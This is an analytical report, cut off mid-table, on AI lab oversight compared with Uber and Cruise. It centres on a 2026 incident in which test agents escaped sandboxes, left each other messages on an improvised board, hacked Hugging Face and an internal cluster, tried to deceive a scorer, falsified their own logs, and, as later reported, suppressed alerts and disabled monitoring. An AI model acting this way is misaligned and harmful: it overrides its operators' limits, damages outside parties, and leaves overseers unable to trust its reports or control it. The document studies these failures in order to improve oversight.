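Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each lab with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks, and Anthropic has begun to let them in. He also proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which is much shorter but still prevents a model from working on its successor as soon as its training ends.

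Amodei notes that some agreements between labs would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The car companies never needed such an agreement, because a state could order any company's cars off the road.

### How well does the comparison with cars hold up?

Before the events of 2026, several researchers had drawn lessons for AI from car crashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) used Uber's crash in Tempe and Tesla's crash in Williston to test categories that AI safety researchers had proposed. One category is "absent supervision", in which nobody is watching the system. Uber seems to fit it, although Raji and Dobbe point out that the company's managers could review video of their drivers and rarely did. Another is "safe interruptibility", the ability to stop a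 system without trouble, which the Tesla driver had but did not use.

They conclude that both companies had the right safety feature and that people failed to use it. They slightly overstate the NTSB's finding, since the board did not name Uber's safety culture as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. Their main point still holds, and it applies directly to AI labs, where an off switch does little good if nobody is watching closely enough to press it.

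AI labs may find it harder than Uber did to keep people watching their systems. Fortune reported that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. At Uber, one safety driver watched one car, and the NTSB thought even that was too much for one person. OpenAI therefore uses automated monitors. Boredom doesn't affect them, but the staff who receive their alerts can still become complacent if most alerts are false.

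Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA on safety, made a more technical comparison in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argued that language models and self-driving cars both rely on statistical guesses without understanding the situation, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. Koopman's point that a system can fail while working as designed also applies to an AI model that cheats on a test, since usually no part of it has malfunctioned.

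Failures at AI labs are harder for outsiders to discover than car crashes. Herzberg died on a public road, the police came, and a camera had filmed the crash. A lab's model can misbehave inside a data centre without an obvious victim, and outsiders may never hear of it. According to Fortune, evidence emerged in September 2026 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. Cruise left the dragging out of its report for a month, even though the victim was in hospital and firefighters were witnesses. A lab could probably keep a purely internal failure quiet for much longer.

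This makes outside investigations harder but internal audit more valuable, because the lab may be the only one with the evidence. A lab also often has better evidence than a car company, because it can store everything its agents wrote and did. The NTSB had to reconstruct Herzberg's last seconds from sensor data and simulations.

Car companies can also measure incidents against miles driven. Waymo can compare its injuries per mile with those of human drivers, even if people argue about the details. AI labs have no agreed unit. They might use hours of agent work, but an hour spent correcting spelling carries much less risk than an hour testing a model's hacking skills. Without a common unit, it's hard to tell whether a lab that reports ten incidents is less safe than one that reports two, or is just looking harder for them.

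US labs also face no close equivalent of California's driverless permits. When OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026, the federal government was still searching for an approach, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, with a new executive order and a draft bill. In August, lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). In November, Amodei was still setting out principles for a law that would require testing and audits.

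Officials have some power over labs. The US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 model in mid-2026, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). This was more like a recall than a permit, because it came after the model's release. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its commitments, but those commitments bind only OpenAI. Some researchers want stronger control over labs through tracking AI chips and capping the computing power a lab may use for training.

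Uber had to test its cars on public roads, so Arizona could end the tests by barring the cars from its roads. A lab tests a model in its own data centre, and the model may cause harm from there before any regulator sees it. The lessons about state permits are therefore hard to apply to labs today, and the lessons about independent safety staff and rules for halting become more important.

AI models may also work against their own safeguards, whereas Uber's software never tried to hide anything from its safety driver. OpenAI now monitors its models for attempts to defeat their safeguards, and Kaplan wants labs to measure how well a model can evade such monitoring. A lab can't assume that a safeguard that worked on the last model will work on a more capable one. The lessons from Uber and Cruise are weaker here because the remedies at those companies were designed for honest mistakes.

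The biggest difference is the scale of the possible harm. Each car crash in this history killed or injured a few people at most. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Forecasts like his and Hubinger's are judgements, and critics suspect that they also serve as marketing. But even a small chance of such an accident changes how a company can learn. Waymo needed millions of miles of driving, including some crashes, to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. AI labs can't gather such a record for a disaster that must not happen even once, so they have to learn from near misses and failures that do little damage.

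## How have AI labs handled serious incidents of their own?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted this publicly a day after it found out, whereas Cruise took a month to describe the dragging in a written report. But OpenAI was much slower than Cruise to notice what had happened. Hugging Face had stopped the attack a week earlier, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May.

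Most of the evidence about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation of how the agents behaved.

### The safeguards OpenAI relied on

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

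Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes without direct internet access | The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software |
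| Separation of the agents from each other | They left each other messages in that service |
| Filters and instructions that restrain OpenAI's public products | OpenAI did not use them in the test |
| Automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on this test |
| Security alerts and on-call staff | A tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack, and staff let the test continue |

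OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the filters. It wanted to know how dangerous the models could be, and filters would have hidden that. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because monitoring an agent doesn't lower its score, and OpenAI already used such monitoring on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Like Uber ATG, OpenAI was working without several layers of protection and relied heavily on one that remained, in this case the sandbox.

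OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim has the same weakness as Uber's test of its new software on the Tempe crash data, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Another alert might not have helped, since staff had already received one and decided to carry on.

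### Who saw the warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, staff found that an intruder had administrator control of the software service, rebuilt it and restarted the tests | OpenAI's security team |
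| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shut them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public |
| 19 July | A tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its role | The public |

The decision on 27 June probably did the most harm. The on-call staff had found the message board and knew that agents were using the software service to move through the network. OpenAI gave no reason for the decision in its report. Staff may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, and so taken an alert as a sign that the test was working.

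The July outage gave OpenAI another chance. Its security team blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally wiped the message board. But the leaders of the response did not know about the board, although the internal team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. At Cruise, too, the people who had to act lacked facts that their colleagues knew.

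OpenAI then discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a computing cluster. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This activity, rather than the break-in at Hugging Face, triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover the connection.

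OpenAI then acted quickly. It blocked the test on 20 July, shut down work with that family of research models by 23 July, and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version it had missed.

OpenAI now also requires on-call staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before this change, on 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the test rather than a reason to let it continue. The rule works only if staff receive the alerts. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in October OpenAI reported finding that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

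### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and described the findings as preliminary. It named the test and GPT-5.6 Sol, and said the agents had used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's servers. It also said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and concerned a different attack, but readers of the account could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the one on Hugging Face.

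The rest came out over the next five weeks:

- On 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It added that the "pre-release" model in its first account was a research prototype that it had never planned to release.
- On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, it described the message board and the attack on its own systems.
- On 26 August, it described the alert on 27 June and the decision to let the test continue.

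OpenAI may not have known on 21 July about the earlier warnings, since different teams held the information. Even in August, its two documents were inconsistent. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote "should have", which, unlike the first wording, admits a failure.

Hugging Face published its own 23-page account in late July, with some help from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's report because it included code and evidence from the company's systems. She also noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

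OpenAI stressed that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true because they concern different companies' customers.

### What METR could see

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's first disclosure. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

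They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

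OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's computing cluster on 19 July. The investigation covered seven questions, most of them similar to ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

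Even on these terms, the investigators corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had first said they did it to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had cheated. OpenAI's summary of 26 August largely matches this, although its technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

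The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, which affects the choice of remedy. If they had only been trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records, all of them small, obvious experiments, and it rarely saw agents trying to deceive people.

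METR acknowledges that its findings are uncertain. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. The reviewing agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records they read. METR saw no sign that the reviewing agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

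The investigation's restricted scope matters more than these errors for understanding OpenAI's safety culture. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned fixes, so it can't explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The NTSB, by contrast, decides what it investigates, and it removed Tesla from an investigation for publishing information too early.

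METR wants labs to log incidents like this one routinely and investigate the most serious in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, those investigations.

### California's allegations and OpenAI's answer

State officials soon demanded more information than OpenAI had volunteered. In August, a coalition of 15 states called on the company to be transparent, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued a subpoena. California opened its own investigation in September.

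On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it. He alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has tested these allegations.

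The most serious allegation concerns undisclosed incidents. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, about two-thirds of the known incidents were undisclosed (author's arithmetic). But the two counts may use different definitions, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

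OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and to its stronger safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, which gives his first point some support. But this argument, like Tesla's defence of its marketing in California, is mainly about whether the state is treating the company fairly, and it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people.

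California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (author's arithmetic), but other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than the penalty.

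### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, says that the Commission's AI Office sent the requests after it found the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient.

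*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December. It could open formal proceedings that month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the decision may slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of OpenAI's current annual revenue of about $70 billion would be $2.1 billion, roughly a thousand times Cruise's combined fines (author's arithmetic).

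But the Commission may not have the power to act. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these tests. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The argument for an exemption is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage and which the company never planned to sell.

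There are two reasonable arguments against applying the exemption. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers has arguably become that, even if nobody intended it. The test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. But people don't usually call an accidental escape a real-world test, and Sol played only a small part. If the exemption applies, the law would be weakest during tests in which labs deliberately switch off some of a model's safeguards.

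### Anthropic's incident

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Euronews. As at OpenAI, a test environment failed to keep the model away from outside systems.

Reporting on Anthropic's incident leaves most of the organisational questions open, including whether staff had earlier warnings, whether Anthropic or one of the three organisations noticed first, how long the access lasted, and when Anthropic found out. The last of these affects how much credit Anthropic deserves for its disclosure. If it searched its old records after hearing about the Hugging Face incident and then reported what it found, it did what a company with a good safety culture would do. If it already knew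 and waited until a rival had disclosed something worse, it deserves much less credit.

### How does this compare with Cruise?

| | Cruise, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Within hours | A week after the attack ended |
| Telling outsiders | Tried to show officials a video the next day, but took a month to describe the dragging in a written report | Told Hugging Face the day it made the connection, and the public a day later |
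| Completeness | Left the worst fact out of two federal reports | Left the missed warnings out for five weeks |
| Correcting statements | Kept a false statement in its notes for reporters for ten days after leaders knew better | Added dated updates to its first account, then published a full report |
| Stopping | Kept its fleet running until the DMV suspended it | Blocked the test within about a day of the alert |
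| Outside investigators | Hired firms examined the staff's conduct and the technical cause | METR examined the agents' conduct |

Once OpenAI knew the facts, it handled almost everything better than Cruise did. It named itself as the source of the attack and stopped the dangerous activity without waiting for a regulator. There is no evidence so far that it knowingly told the public something false, as Cruise did when it claimed that its car had stopped immediately.

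This comparison makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, because OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret. Hugging Face had already gone public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the FBI also knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI still deserves some credit for choosing differently from Cruise, which left out the dragging even though it also had little chance of keeping it secret.

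OpenAI did worse than Cruise at noticing its incident. Cruise's engineer worked out overnight what had happened, while OpenAI took until a week after the attack had ended, even though it had the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's incident was harder to detect, because an agent's break-in can look like ordinary network traffic, while a robotaxi that hits somebody stops in a public street. But OpenAI made detection harder still by not running its monitoring on the test.

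The public also knows less about who made the decisions at OpenAI than at Cruise. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise set out who knew about the dragging, when they knew and what they wrote to each other, and nobody has published anything similar about OpenAI. OpenAI's own report refers only to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders", so outsiders can't tell how senior the people were who saw the warnings, or whether anyone argued for stopping the test. California's suit may eventually make such records public, as lawsuits against Tesla did.

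Incidents that harm nobody outside the lab are a better test of candour, but there is little evidence of how labs handle them. OpenAI waited until November to announce the agent's escape that led to its September pause, and it did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki page before evidence of it emerged. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and a lab may need several weeks to understand an incident well enough to describe it accurately. A list of the dates when OpenAI discovered each of the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint, and when it first told anyone outside, would show whether its openness about Hugging Face was typical.

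## Which of these oversight practices do AI labs have?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published who decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, and both have given a body outside management some influence over that decision. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed less. None of the five is known to have an internal auditor who checks its safety work and reports to the board.

Most of the evidence comes from the labs' frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for what safeguards a model's capabilities require before the lab continues developing or releasing it. A framework shows what a lab has promised, which may differ from what its staff do. Uber ATG, for example, clearly banned its safety drivers from using phones, but one of them still did.

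In the table, "published" means a specific public rule exists, and "asserted" means the lab describes the practice without giving rules an outsider could check. A lab marked "unknown" may still have the practice.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person or body decides on releases | Published | Published | Asserted | Unknown | Unknown |
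| A body outside management can delay a release | Published for some decisions | Published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safety staff report separately from product staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internal audit covers AI safety | Unknown, but a yearly outside check is published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outsiders test or review models | Published, with conditions | Asserted | Asserted | Unknown | Unknown |
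| Staff can report concerns safely | Published | Published | Required by law, details unknown | Required by law, details unknown | Required by law, details unknown |
| Rules can loosen because of rivals | Published: yes | Published: yes, in the 2025 version | Published: yes, in a 2025 version | Unknown | Unknown |

### Who can delay a release?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

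OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the commercial company's board, but many of the foundation's other directors do. The tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

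Cruise's safety staff had no such power on the day after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But the committee can act only on problems it knows about. It can require changes to safety procedures, so it could have ordered monitoring of tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in if someone had told it that those tests were unmonitored.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a lab in a close race will find that argument tempting. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer while he was also its chief science officer. Uber ATG's head of operations had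 a similar double role.

The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The board's chairperson, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

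Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on a risky release. If there is none, the trust's main power is to replace directors, which takes longer than a launch decision.

Outside shareholders have little chance of making Anthropic respect the trust's terms. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that shareholders can sue to enforce the terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year. With Anthropic worth about $1.2 trillion, that stake would cost on the order of $100 billion (author's arithmetic).

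Formal power can also fail when a board uses it. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that directors need the support of staff. Staff might react differently if a board stopped a dangerous launch, because an independent review attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety.

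A rule set in advance has worked at least once, when OpenAI's framework required it to slow the development of its Astra model in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause that month as the company's first in response to safety concerns. Within days, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to update rules from early 2025, but it is worth checking whether the new version keeps the rule that had just delayed a valuable model.

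Google (2026) states that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Outsiders cannot tell from this alone whether product managers can outvote safety staff there. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

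### Schuett's case for internal audit

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) described how AI developers could adopt the three lines of defence that banks and other companies use. Research and product teams would form the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. He argued that this would expose risks that everyone assumed someone else was handling.

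In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks than management does, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He conceded that auditors slow a company down, that management can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious at an AI lab, because few people understand the systems and most of those who do build models.

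Many useful audit questions don't require such expertise, though. An auditor at OpenAI could have picked 20 hacking tests in the spring of 2026 and asked for the monitoring records for each. OpenAI would have had no such records for ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in.

Anthropic has come closest to publicly adopting the model. In 2024 it described its board, supported by the trust and outside partners, as its third line of defence. But auditors are supposed to report to the board, so a board can't easily be its own auditor. Two of Anthropic's directors at the time were also executives.

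Anthropic now promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy and, about once a year, a third-party review. The outside reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, such as getting required approvals, but not whether its decisions, including the decision to approve a model, were good.

Alphabet and Meta have been listed companies for years and have internal auditors, but it is unclear whether those auditors ever look at model safety.

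### Outside testing and review

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US government's AI safety institute test major models before and after release. Both also use private testers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. Google DeepMind promises on its *Frontier Safety* page to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to do so.

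Anthropic has also set rules for outside review of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain why it thinks its models are safe enough. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. METR had to accept tighter limits on what it could publish about OpenAI.

Anthropic's scheme has two large gaps. First, a full review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Second, reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so a model may be in use before they finish. Anthropic says it would like to move the review earlier.

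A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If models normally improve as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, doubling that rate would mean improving by the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in a year.

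In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that AI could do a very large share of the research without triggering a compulsory review.

### Can staff raise concerns safely?

In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice, and later published its policy on raising concerns. The old agreements would have discouraged criticism from the people who knew the most and no longer feared for their jobs.

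Anthropic promises not to use such clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. In a late-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it wrote that it expected to share more about whistleblowing soon, and its 2026 policy is fairly detailed:

- Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer.
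- The company promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the person from retaliation.
- The board gets a summary every quarter, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk.
- If the complaint is about the officer, a director must be able to receive it.

This would have served Robbie Miller better than emailing seven executives and lawyers at Uber, but it might not have covered him. He complained about frequent accidents and poorly trained drivers, which may not have breached any written policy. An Anthropic employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has the same problem.

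Anthropic also shares its Risk Reports internally so staff can challenge them. Since July 2026 it has guaranteed the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. Two hundred readers should be enough if they feel free to object, but more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging and the company still left it out of its report.

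### Can the rules loosen when a rival moves first?

All five labs have revised their frameworks since early 2025.

| Lab and date | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To focus on the most important risks and set clearer requirements |
| xAI, December 2025 and June 2026 | A "risk management framework" became a "frontier artificial intelligence framework" and took up terms from the EU's code of practice | None established |
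| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind | One lab can't control the overall risk, and pausing alone could let the least careful labs set the pace |
| Meta, April 2026 | A new framework that covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical and biological risks | Protections have to keep pace with more capable models |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Extra capability levels to track, stricter security and a governance section | To match safeguards to the severity of each risk |

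*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to use its exception only if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, publicly admits that it is relaxing a requirement, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than the rival. The public admission is the most useful condition because outsiders can check it. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

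Anthropic's change was larger. Its 2026 policy commits it to a delay in only two situations involving rivals. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

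Neither situation resembles late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, so neither has a clear lead, and a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the other commitment. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough. The policy therefore constrains Anthropic least in a close race with a reckless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic would reply that a promise it could not keep in such a race would protect nobody. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* largely agrees, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and notes that the new reports still rely mostly on Anthropic's own claims about itself.

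Under the original idea of a responsible scaling policy, a company promised not to train a more powerful model until its safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop that idea in 2023, explains that the promise was meant to give staff an urgent reason to build the safeguards. Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap of safety goals to create that urgency. It grades its own progress, and missing a goal does not stop training.

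Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Astra's delay suggests that written rules can constrain labs even when they are racing each other. Anthropic paused that autumn, although neither of its commitments about rivals seems to have required it to. Such a voluntary pause is welcome, but outsiders can't count on another one if the rules don't require it.

### How independent reviewers grade the labs

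Experts recruited by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. They used American school grades, converted to numbers with an A worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Fourth place, up from sixth |
| xAI | F, seventh place, down from fourth |

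In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best of the nine companies got a B for governance and accountability, and four failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent existential harm. The numerical scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But Meta calls its new framework "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Both claims can be right, since a framework can cover more risks while promising less about each.

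These grades measure disclosure at least as much as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a lab that does careful work in private would score badly. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looked more narrowly at risk management and gave Anthropic the top score, 35 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. The two groups used different methods, but both ranked these two labs highest and gave neither a good score. Both groups relied mostly on documents, though, and a reviewer who read only Uber's rulebook would not have learned that supervisors rarely watched the video.

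### The laws in force

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the website TensorFeed, its heaviest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

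| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
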